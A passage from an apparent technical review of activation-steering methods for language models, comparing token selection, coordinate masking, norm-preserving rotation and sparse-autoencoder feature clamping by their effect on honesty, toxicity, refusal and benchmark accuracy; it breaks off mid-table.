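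On Qwen, StTP lost at most about 0.6 points under honesty steering, so the problem depends on the model as well as the method. The problem is also not visible in the behaviour scores, since StTP had the best honesty score of the three methods on Llama. An operator would have to check where ordinary text falls relative to the threshold before relying on it, or include neutral text when fitting it, as DSAS does with its control set.

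### Steering the prompt or only the response

A simpler way to steer fewer tokens is to steer only those the model generates, not those in the prompt. Herbster and colleagues tried this with all three methods, choosing the best layer and strength again. Each cell gives the behaviour score with every token steered, then with only the response steered.

| Method | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
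|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steering | 75 → 38 | 78 → 62 | 80 → 45 | 71 → 60 |
| StTP | 77 → 42 | 75 → 62 | 66 → 47 | 77 → 58 |
| StMP | 62 → 42 | 71 → 62 | 54 → 39 | 78 → 58 |

Leaving the prompt unsteered weakened every method, especially for honesty. On Llama, plain steering kept only 27% of its honesty shift and 70% of its compassion shift. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to write. Otherwise, the response tokens would keep drawing on those instructions through attention, and steering would have to counteract them at every step.

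In these tests the bad behaviour came from the prompt. This explanation suggests that the prompt tokens may matter less when the behaviour comes from the model's training, so the result may not fully carry over to that case. For honesty, the researchers chose the highest strengths they tried for StTP and StMP, so stronger steering of the response might have closed some of the gap. They ran the benchmarks only with every token steered, so the results don't show how much accuracy response-only steering would save.

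### Steering a random fraction of tokens

Plain steering can also skip tokens without any probe. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, toss a biased coin for each one:

h' = h + mαv, where m = 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Stochastic token steering (STS), or Bernoulli sparse steering, takes the direction v from sparse-autoencoder features. The probability p is the token budget, the fraction of tokens it may steer.

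They tested it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both without instruction tuning. Steering had to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic, or make continuations of neutral text express fear or sadness. On Llama, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Emotions needed more tokens, and steering 70% gave over 75% of the full gain. On Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, so sparser steering produced more fluent text.

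Steering half the tokens gave far more than half the toxicity reduction, which seems better than the earlier calculation would allow. But toxicity can't fall below zero, so steering every token may have been more than enough. If so, steering every token at a lower strength would also have kept most of the effect. Eshraghi and colleagues set the strength for full steering and didn't change it when they varied how many tokens they steered, so their main comparison doesn't show whether skipping tokens at random works better than steering all of them more weakly.

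They found that the best steering strength tends to rise as the token budget falls. Getting the most out of the method therefore requires steering the remaining tokens harder, which offsets some of the benefit of skipping the others.

They also tested an opposite approach, stochastic block steering, which relies on the outsized influence of early tokens. It makes one coin toss per sequence to decide whether to steer all of the first 32 or 64 tokens or none. At equal values of p, separate tosses for each token shifted the behaviour more. With p at 50%, they raised fear on Llama about twice as much as the 32-token block did. But this comparison favours separate tosses, because a short block covers few of the tokens in a long text even when it is steered. When both methods steered the same number of tokens, the better one depended on the task.

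### Choosing the tokens under a fixed budget

Random skipping is a baseline for judging token-selection methods. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules with the same budget, direction, layer and strength, so that only the choice of tokens varied. It used the same two models and three targets as the random-skipping experiments.

One candidate is uncertainty. In Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), which Hu and colleagues published in 2026, a separately trained value model adjusts the output probabilities at tokens where the language model is unsure what to write next. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token probabilities qᵢ:

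H = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Entropy is high when many continuations are about equally likely and low when one dominates. The idea is that high-entropy points decide where the text goes, so steering there should matter most. Eshraghi and colleagues used only this selection rule, without SIA's value model or its search over several candidate replies, so their results test entropy as a signal rather than SIA as a whole. Their version steers in the middle layers, before the model has computed the next token's probabilities, so it decides whether to steer using the entropy from the previous step.

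Another rule, contrastive feature projection (CFP), steers the tokens that agree least with the target. If v̂ points towards the wanted behaviour, CFP steers a token when

h · v̂ ≤ τ

CFP's rule is close to StTP's, except that the threshold τ comes from the budget instead of a probe. The researchers adjusted τ on held-out text until CFP steered the required fraction of tokens.

CFP considers each token separately, so it can't tell a brief dip from a reply that has been drifting away from the target for some time. Closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering (CLABS) adds a memory. It first rescales the projection h · v̂ to a standardised alignment a, measured in standard deviations from its usual value. It then computes how far the current token falls short of a set level a*, updates a running average of recent shortfalls, and uses both to set the probability of steering:

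e = a* − a

ē = (1 − β) × (previous ē) + βe

p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The constant p₀ keeps the average number of steered tokens within the budget. In the experiments, a* was 0.75, κ₁ was 1, and κ₂ and β were both 0.2, which makes ē an average over roughly the last five tokens.

Suppose the current token falls short by 0.5. If the text was on target before this, ē is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and adds 0.02 to the steering probability. After a long run of equal shortfalls, ē is 0.5 and adds 0.1. The current shortfall adds 0.5 in both cases, so the memory changes the probability by 8 percentage points.

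A rule like this forms a loop, since steering changes the alignment of later tokens, which changes the next steering decision. Such loops can oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues analysed CLABS in a simplified linear model, in which a fraction φ of the alignment carries over from one token to the next and each steered token adds g to it. They proved that the average shortfall settles to a steady value if

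0 ≤ φ − gκ₁ < 1 and gκ₂ < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκ₁)/β

With β = 0.2, the right-hand side of the second condition is at least 9, which leaves κ₂ a wide margin. The first condition is tighter. When κ₁ is 1, it requires g, the effect of one steered token, to be at most φ. The proof applies only to the linear model, and a real language model may not behave the same way.

### How much the choice of tokens matters

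CFP and CLABS shifted the behaviour more than every other selection rule at equal budgets, on both models and all three targets. The gap was widest at the smallest budgets, where they shifted it two to three times as much as the entropy rules and random selection did. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, because the rules then steered mostly the same tokens. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full shift on fear and sadness.

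To measure text quality, Eshraghi and colleagues had the steered models answer 200 AlpacaEval instructions. Steering every token away from toxicity raised the perplexity of Gemma's answers from 23.0 without steering to 41.2.

| Selection rule | 20% of tokens | 50% of tokens | 80% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| High entropy | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| Least aligned (CFP) | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
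| Accumulated shortfall (CLABS) | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

It would be wrong to pair CLABS's 23.9 with the 89% to 92% above, because this table is for toxicity and those shares are for emotions. The researchers also measured perplexity under emotion steering, on one model for each emotion:

| Target and model | Unsteered | CLABS, half the tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, Gemma 2 2B | 23.0 | 25.4 | 48.6 |
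| Sadness, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 23.6 | 40.3 |

CLABS avoided about nine-tenths of the rise in perplexity while keeping about nine-tenths of the shift. Steering every token more weakly would probably not do as well. If cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength, fear steering at 90% strength would still give a perplexity of about 42. That estimate assumes that the shift is proportional to the strength, and the experiment included no run that steered every token at reduced strength.

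CFP's and CLABS's low perplexities under toxicity steering may have another cause. Ordinary instructions are rarely toxic, so answers to them may already match the target, and a threshold set on toxicity data may then select fewer tokens than the budget allows. The researchers checked that every rule kept to its budget on the prompts used to measure behaviour, but they report no such check for the AlpacaEval instructions. The fear steering results make this explanation less likely to be complete. Ordinary answers aren't fearful, so they shouldn't lead the rule to select fewer tokens, yet CLABS's perplexity at half the tokens was still 25.4, compared with 33.1 for random selection.

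A separate test on toxic prompts shows how much of CLABS's advantage comes from its memory. The researchers steered half of Gemma's tokens using versions of the rule with parts removed, and measured the drop in the toxicity score.

| Version of CLABS | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
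| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Unsteered text had a perplexity of 8.4. Most of the gain over a constant probability comes from considering the current token. The memory adds another 0.03, which is not much larger than the variation of 0.02 between runs, so CFP is a reasonable choice for an operator who wants a simpler rule, especially at larger budgets.

These experiments provide weaker evidence about accuracy than about fluency. Eshraghi and colleagues ran no benchmark with right and wrong answers, such as MMLU or GSM8K. Two judge models compared the steered answers with unsteered ones. They preferred CLABS's answers about 56% of the time when half of Gemma's tokens were steered away from toxicity. Under fear steering this fell to between 44% and 47%, compared with 38% to 40% when every token was steered, and the judges slightly preferred CFP's answers to those from CLABS. All the selection rules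 were also used with three corrections. One restored each activation's original length, another capped its projection onto the steering direction, and a repetition penalty made the model less likely to reuse tokens. Without these corrections the perplexities would probably be higher, and the gaps between the rules might change.

### Steering only some coordinates of a token

The same argument applies within a single token. A steering vector changes thousands of numbers in the activation, many of which may carry no information about the behaviour. SADI (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2025) uses a mask to steer only the K coordinates that differ most between two sets of examples. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) points out that SADI selects these coordinates in advance, so the selection can't adapt to how a coordinate behaves at a particular token.

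Their own method, Gated Activation steering via Posterior and Separability (GAPS), combines a fixed mask with one that it recomputes for every token. They call each coordinate a neuron. The fixed mask keeps a neuron only if its values differ reliably between examples of unwanted and wanted behaviour. For each neuron, they compute the probability A that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. A neuron that carries no information has A = 0.5. GAPS keeps those where

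|A − 0.5| > 7σ₀, with σ₀ = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples of each kind, and σ₀ is the standard deviation A would have by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is about 0.015, so the method keeps a neuron if A is below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The second mask checks whether a neuron currently has a value typical of the unwanted behaviour. GAPS fits one bell curve to the neuron's values in the unwanted examples and another to its values in the wanted ones. It steers the neuron only if its present value x is more likely under the unwanted curve:

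P(unwanted | x) = f₁(x) / [f₁(x) + f₂(x)] > 0.5

Here f₁ and f₂ are the heights of the unwanted and wanted curves at x. If the two curves are equally wide, the rule simply asks which average is closer. The full method multiplies both masks with the steering vector, coordinate by coordinate, and keeps the gate g of a method such as CAST or DSAS:

h' = h + αg(m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ v)

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B. The tasks were to reduce toxic continuations and to stop the models from mentioning one of seven everyday concepts, such as babies or football. For each method, they report the lowest toxicity or concept score at which perplexity rose by no more than 5% and the probability of the correct MMLU option fell by no more than 3% of its original value. Toxicity is the share of toxic continuations, and the concept score is a percentage of the unsteered model's score.

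| Method | Gemma, toxicity | Qwen, toxicity | Gemma, concept score | Qwen, concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 68.0% | 66.4% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 53.1% | 59.2% |

GAPS improved all eight combinations of model, gate and task. The mask that responds to the current token contributed most, and on its own it did better than the fixed mask in seven of the eight combinations. With DSAS on Gemma, toxicity was 2.06% with the fixed mask alone, 1.26% with the responsive mask alone and 0.48% with both.

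One of the comparisons directly addresses whether leaving already aligned activations alone helps. An alternative mask steered a neuron whenever its value lay within the usual range for unwanted text, even if the value was just as typical of wanted text. GAPS's responsive mask, which skips neurons whose values fit the wanted text better, scored lower in all eight combinations.

This table, like the earlier comparison of gates on toxicity, gives no recovered share, but Fereidouni and colleagues also plotted capability against behaviour over a range of strengths. At equal toxicity, Gemma kept a substantially higher MMLU score with GAPS than without it, while on Qwen the methods scored about the same over most of the range. For concept removal, GAPS benefited MMLU on Qwen but had almost no benefit on Gemma. These MMLU scores are the average probability of the correct option, which can fall without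 changing the answer the model picks, so they don't translate directly into points of accuracy.

When GAPS removes coordinates from v, it changes the direction of steering as well as the amount, and the new direction varies from token to token. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better direction, and the published ablations don't separate this from the benefit of steering less.

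## Keeping the length of the activation fixed

Gates and token selection reduce how often a method steers, but the method still adds an ordinary steering vector to the tokens it does steer. This changes an activation's length, or norm, as well as its direction. Researchers who prefer rotation think that the direction carries the behaviour, and that changing the length only takes the activation outside the range that the later layers handled in training. They therefore rotate the activation towards the steering direction and keep its length fixed.

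Good evidence suggests that an activation's length, or norm, carries little information about behaviour. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The average norms differed by less than 1% at each of the model's 32 layers. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also reports that norms vary little between inputs at the same layer. So a method can probably change behaviour without changing the norm, but this doesn't show that changing the norm does harm.

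### How much addition changes the length

If v̂ is the steering direction with length 1, plain steering multiplies the norm by

‖h + αv̂‖ / ‖h‖ = √[1 + (2α v̂·h + α²) / ‖h‖²]

The result depends on the strength α and on how far the activation already points along v̂. For an activation of length 50, the new lengths are:

| Strength α | v̂·h = −25 | v̂·h = 0 | v̂·h = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.8 | 51.0 | 55.7 |
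| 50 | 50.0 | 70.7 | 86.6 |

Adding a steering vector can shorten an activation that points away from the steering direction. The middle column is the most typical case, because two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. In that case, adding a vector a fifth as long as the activation makes the activation only 2% longer, so the change in length matters mainly when steering is strong.

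### Why norms grow with depth

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the norm of the sum tends to grow. If every layer added a vector of length u at right angles to the sum so far, the norm after n additions would be u√n. Real growth is less regular. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that norms in Qwen 2.5 7B rise quickly in the early layers, level off in the middle and rise sharply again near the output.

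Because of this growth, the same coefficient tends to turn the activation less at deeper layers. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 20 by 27 degrees, but one of length 200 by only 3 degrees. Steering by addition therefore requires adjusting the coefficient for each layer, whereas rotating by a given angle turns the activation by the same amount at every layer. This makes rotation convenient, but it isn't a strong argument for it. Making the coefficient proportional to each layer's typical norm, which keeps Raj's relative strength constant, solves the same problem.

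### What RMS normalisation does to a longer vector

Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation before each attention and feed-forward step. For an activation of d numbers,

RMS(h) = √[(h₁² + … + h_d²) / d] = ‖h‖ / √d

LN(h) = [h / RMS(h)] ⊙ g

where g is a learned list of scaling factors, one for each coordinate. If h doubles in length, RMS(h) doubles too, and LN(h) stays the same. The next attention or feed-forward step therefore never receives the extra length. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that addition before normalisation already amounts to a rotation, in the plane that contains h and v̂.

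The extra length still matters, because the model adds the output of each step to the activation as it was before normalisation. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, it turns an activation of length 50 by 11.3 degrees but one of length 100 by only 5.7 degrees. Lengthening the activation therefore weakens the influence of later layers. This is a more precise version of the claim that a longer activation falls outside the familiar range. Aparin and Gaintseva test this version by comparing additions and rotations that reach the same angle.

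### Angular Steering: rotation in a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen's method, Angular Steering, works in a plane that is the same for every input. They compute an ordinary steering vector at every steering point, which gives one candidate direction per point. The candidate most similar to the others becomes the first axis, b₁. For the second axis, b₂, they take the direction along which the candidates vary most and remove the part that lies along b₁. The method then splits off the part of the activation that lies in the plane and sets it at an angle θ from b₁:

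p = (b₁·h)b₁ + (b₂·h)b₂

h' = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

At θ = 0 the whole of that part points along the behaviour, and at 180 degrees it points the opposite way. The rest of the activation, h − p, doesn't change. Since it is perpendicular to the plane, the total length stays the same:

‖h'‖² = ‖h − p‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖²

Vu and Nguyen apply this edit after each normalisation step, to the vector that the next attention or feed-forward step takes as input, rather than to the residual stream itself. Nothing rescales the vector after that point, so a change in its length would directly affect the computation.

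An adaptive variant rotates an activation only if b₁·h is positive. This token-level threshold is much like CFP's.

Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive variant by steering refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Every 10 degrees around the circle, they ran short versions of MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about ambiguous sentences. Accuracy stayed near the unsteered level on every model except Qwen 2.5 3B, which lost accuracy on all the tests between 160 and 280 degrees. They suspect that another feature dominates the plane in that model. Each short test has only 100 questions, so the standard error is 4.6 points at 70% accuracy, and smaller losses could easily have gone unnoticed.

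These scores also don't isolate the effect of rotation. Harmless prompts tend to project negatively on b₁, so the adaptive rule may have left much of each exam question unsteered. Without that rule, the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles.

The choice of plane also matters. Vu and Nguyen repeated the experiment in the plane of h and b₁, where plain steering also moves the activation. This table gives the highest perplexity at any angle.

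| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane | Plane of h and b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

Benchmark accuracy also fell substantially when activations were rotated in the plane of h and b₁, except near 90 degrees. Both versions keep the length fixed, so a fixed length alone doesn't prevent capability loss. A likely reason is that rotation can still move an activation far. Angular Steering can move it by at most 2‖p‖, where p is the part of the activation in the plane of rotation. If the activation has length 50 and its part in the fixed plane has length 10, the largest possible change is 20. In a plane that contains h, p is the whole activation, so the largest possible change is 100.

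### Spherical Steering: rotation towards the steering vector

You and colleagues rotate in that riskier plane but control how far the activation turns. Their method, Spherical Steering, measures the angle θ between h and v̂ and covers a fraction t of it:

h' = ‖h‖ [ (sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ) ĥ + (sin(tθ) / sin θ) v̂ ]

Here ĥ is the activation rescaled to length 1. If h and v̂ are perpendicular and t is 0.3, the activation turns by 27 degrees and becomes (0.89ĥ + 0.45v̂) times its original length. At t = 1, it points along v̂ and has no component in its original direction.

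A gate sets t for each token from the cosine s between h and v̂:

δ = −tanh(κs)

t = 0 if δ ≤ β, otherwise α(δ − β)/(1 − β)

The strength α lies between 0 and 1, the threshold β controls how often the gate opens, and κ controls how steeply it responds. With κ = 20, β = 0.3 and α = 0.8, an activation with a cosine of −0.01 doesn't change, while one with a cosine of −0.05 turns slightly more than halfway to v̂. A small difference in alignment can therefore determine whether an activation gets no steering or a very large rotation.

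In the main test, two models were steered towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA. The multiple-choice score averages three measures of how well the model ranks true answers above false ones. When the models wrote their own answers, one judge model rated whether each answer was truthful and another rated whether it was informative.

| Model and method | Multiple-choice score | Truthful | Informative |
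|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 38.2% | 82.3% | 58.6% |
| Plain steering | 40.5% | 84.6% | 58.7% |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2% | 82.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 39.2% | 83.7% | 88.9% |
| Plain steering | 43.2% | 99.0% | 68.6% |
| Spherical Steering | 51.6% | 88.0% | 88.4% |

Informativeness is the closest thing here to a measure of capability. On Qwen, plain steering lost 20.3 points of it and Spherical Steering lost 0.5. That would be a recovered share of 98% if both methods had shifted truthfulness equally, but in free writing it rose by only 4.4 points under Spherical Steering, against 15.3 under plain steering. On multiple-choice questions, Spherical Steering gained more, with 12.4 points against 4.1. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, which counts as truthful but uninformative, so plain steering may have gained its truthfulness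 in free writing partly by making the model decline to answer.

You et al. also report gains on five other multiple-choice benchmarks for Llama. Spherical Steering beat the best competing method by 11 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and by 10 on StoryCloze, which asks for the better ending to a short story. But they set aside training questions from each benchmark, apparently to build a steering vector for it, so these gains are on the target task and don't show how well the model keeps unrelated abilities.

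A fixed length did not prevent damage when the rotation was large. On the Llama 3.1 8B base model, You and colleagues raised α in steps up to 1:

| Strength | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 59.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.7 | 86.1% | 42.8% |
| 1.0 | 96.9% | 11.7% |

The gate did more to limit this kind of damage, at least on Qwen. The product of truthfulness and informativeness stayed stable up to α = 1 with the gate, but fell sharply once α exceeded 0.6 without it. The method therefore limits damage partly by steering fewer tokens.

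A comparison without the gate provides better evidence for rotation. You et al. measured damage by the fall in effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a set of activations occupies. When rotation and addition each lowered effective rank by about 50, rotation scored 8 to 10 points higher on multiple-choice questions. However, effective rank is only a stand-in for capability, and a model could lose some effective rank without losing accuracy on other tasks.

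Steering two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of one raised informativeness from 62.9% to 90.3% and slightly improved multiple-choice scores. With four or five layers, both measures dropped below their best levels.

### Selective Steering: rotation only at layers that separate the classes

Dang and Ngo put the choice of layers at the centre of their method, Selective Steering. They build the plane as Vu and Nguyen do, but steer a layer only if the average activations m₁ and m₂ of the two classes project onto b₁ with opposite signs:

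(b₁·m₁)(b₁·m₂) < 0

The method steers a layer where the two classes' projections are 3 and −2 but skips one where they are 5 and 1, although the classes are almost as far apart there. Dang and Ngo reason that early layers have not yet separated the classes, so steering there mostly disturbs unrelated information.

At the chosen layers, Selective Steering turns the in-plane part p by θ, wherever it starts. With c₁ = b₁·h and c₂ = b₂·h:

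h' = h − p + (c₁ cos θ − c₂ sin θ)b₁ + (c₁ sin θ + c₂ cos θ)b₂

Angular Steering instead rotates p to the angle θ. If p starts at 70 degrees and θ is 200 degrees, p ends at 200 degrees under Angular Steering and at 270 degrees under Selective Steering, which adds θ to the starting angle.

The target was again refusal. Dang and Ngo claim about 100% capability retention across nine models, but their results cover eight. They tested each method at the angle that gave the best target score, which is the share of test replies that a classifier judged to show the intended change. Each cell in this table gives the average accuracy on 100-question versions of ARC, GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande, followed by the target score.

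| Model | Unsteered accuracy | Angular Steering | Adaptive Angular Steering | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8% | 52.8% / 74.0% | 69.8% / 77.9% | 71.3% / 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.8% | 9.5% / 70.2% | 39.5% / 76.9% | 41.3% / 79.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.0% | 28.5% / 82.7% | 63.0% / 84.6% | 62.0% / 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61.8% | 8.3% / 13.5% | 59.3% / 39.4% | 60.0% / 74.0% |
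| Qwen 2.5 3B | 70.5% | 0.3% / 51.0% | 66.3% / 70.2% | 70.3% / 84.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.8% | 69.3% / 86.5% | 73.8% / 87.5% | 76.3% / 87.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 74.0% | 58.5% / 82.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 78.0% / 67.3% | 78.3% / 68.3% |

Selective Steering averaged 64.7% accuracy across the eight models, compared with 64.9% without steering. It has no gate on the input, so the rotation also ran on the exam questions. Its target score matched or exceeded that of adaptive Angular Steering on every model, so weaker steering doesn't explain its higher accuracy. Most of the accuracy gap between the two methods comes from Gemma 2 2B, where adaptive Angular Steering failed badly.

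The effect on text quality varied more between models. Averaged over all angles, the share of repeated four-token sequences on Gemma 2 2B was 82% with Angular Steering and 2% with Selective Steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 10% with either method.

It is hard to tell from these experiments how much of the accuracy lost under plain steering Selective Steering recovers. On six of the eight models, the published accuracies for plain steering and Angular Steering are identical on every benchmark. Two different methods are unlikely to match so exactly, so the plain steering baseline may be wrong. The accuracies differ on Llama 3.2 3B, where plain steering averaged 44.5% and Selective Steering recovered the whole 17.5-point loss with a slightly higher target score. But even on that model, plain steering and Angular Steering have identical target scores.

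### Whether the layers or the fixed length earn the result

Dang and Ngo credit both the exact rotation and the layer selection in their method, and they ran an ablation for each. To test the layer selection, they kept the rotation and changed which layers they steered. To test the rotation, they kept the selected layers and used Angular Steering's formula instead. The table lists the target scores.

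| Version | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Steering | 74.0% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| Random half of the layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| First half | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Second half | 3.8% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| All layers | 30.8% | 54.8% | 27.9% |
| Selected layers, Angular Steering's formula | 2.9% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

They read the last row as proof that a fixed norm is essential, because they believe that Angular Steering's formula changes the norm. They show that the formula can alter the activation at θ = 0, and infer that it must alter the length. That does not follow, because a vector can change direction and keep its length, and the earlier calculation shows that this is what happens. Unless their code differs from the published formula, the ablation compares two rotations that both preserve the norm.

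The poor result is more likely due to the choice of angle. Dang and Ngo chose θ to suit Selective Steering, which rotates p by θ, and then used the same value in Angular Steering's formula, which rotates p to the angle θ. That formula might have done much better on these layers with a value of θ chosen for it.

The evidence for layer selection is stronger. The versions that differ only in their layers all keep the norm fixed, yet their scores on Qwen 2.5 3B range from 0% to 84.6%. The comparison still favours the selected layers somewhat, since Dang and Ngo again chose the angle for them. Neither ablation measured benchmark accuracy, but the main results bear on it. Angular Steering also preserves the norm, and with every layer steered it scored below 10% on five of the eight models, so a fixed norm is clearly not enough to protect capability. Dang and Ngo did not test whether it helps at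 all once the layers are well chosen, which would require adding a vector at those same layers and letting the length change.

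## Steering along sparse-autoencoder features

Rotation changes how an activation moves towards the steering vector, but not the vector itself. The vector includes every average difference between the two sets of examples used to make it. If the joyful responses in a training set are also shorter and contain more exclamation marks, the vector for joy pushes towards those traits too. Researchers who steer along sparse-autoencoder features blame this mixing for much of the capability loss. They expect a direction that represents one concept to disturb the model less while shifting the target behaviour by the same amount.

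### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model's activations at one layer, without labels. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. ReLU does this to every negative entry, JumpReLU to every entry below a learned threshold, and TopK to all but the k largest. Each remaining entry is the value of one feature, and a feature fires on a token when its value is above zero. The matching column of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the feature's direction. The activation is then a sum of a few directions, a constant, and an error e that the SAE failed to capture:

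h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec + e

Training rewards the SAE for keeping e small while using few features per token. Researchers hope this makes each feature represent one recognisable concept.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model. The SAE represents each token's activation, a vector of 3,072 numbers, as a combination of at most 32 of its 24,576 features.

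### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

One way to steer with a feature is to treat its direction as an ordinary steering vector and add αdᵢ to every token. CFP and CLABS, the token-selection rules described earlier, use feature directions this way.

Clamping is the other common way. The operator encodes the activation, sets zᵢ to a fixed value c, decodes the result and adds the error e back. Since the decoder is linear apart from a constant, everything else cancels:

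h' = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

With clamping, the size of the push depends on how strongly the feature already fires. In this made-up example, the operator adds 10dᵢ, clamps the feature to 10, or clamps it to 0. Each cell gives the multiple of dᵢ added at each token.

| Feature's value before steering | Add 10 | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not firing) | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | +10 | +7 | −3 |
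| 12 | +10 | −2 | −12 |

Clamping a feature to a high value changes activations most on tokens where the concept is absent. On an exam question unrelated to refusal, clamping a refusal feature to 10 is the same as adding 10dᵢ. High clamps therefore do nothing to protect ordinary inputs, and any reduction in capability loss has to come from the direction dᵢ. Clamping to zero, by contrast, changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive.

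Some implementations leave out the error e, so the model continues from the SAE's imperfect copy of every activation. O'Brien and colleagues tested Phi-3 Mini with this copy and no steering. Its MMLU score fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while its GSM8K score rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. Their steering experiments added the error back, so poor reconstruction can't explain the losses they found there.

### A refusal feature that damages arithmetic

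To find a feature for refusal, O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features fired while it refused. Fifty-two features fired on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped each of these to a value of 12 on 250 test prompts and chose the one that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

They compared it with a system prompt instruction to be responsible, and with attention steering, which increases the weight some attention heads give to that prompt. The refusal rates below come from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many disguised requests.

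| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

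Steering also helped against Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. Clamping the feature to 12 lowered the attack's average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%. The system prompt lowered it to 29.4% and reduced the MMLU score by less than a point.

The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so refused questions do not explain the lower scores. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than the others, and accuracy fell even in subjects such as maths. These results suggest that the feature represents more than refusal.

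The experiment didn't include a mean-difference vector, so the recovered share can't be calculated. Attention steering provides a rough comparison, because the model refused about as many unsafe prompts with it as with the feature clamped to 10. The model scored only 2.3 points lower on MMLU and 0.9 points lower on GSM8K with attention steering than with the clamped feature. At that level of refusal, steering with the feature had little advantage over a method that doesn't look for separate concepts.

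The damage may occur because refusal in particular is closely tied to other abilities. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. This could lower benchmark scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature did. The model also began to produce made-up facts, such as that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the damage isn't specific to safety features, although testing one other feature isn't enough to establish how common it is.

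### Two features with the same effect and different costs

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with two features and a range of clamp values. Two settings happened to produce exactly the same refusal rate, which allows a matched comparison.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 59.8% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
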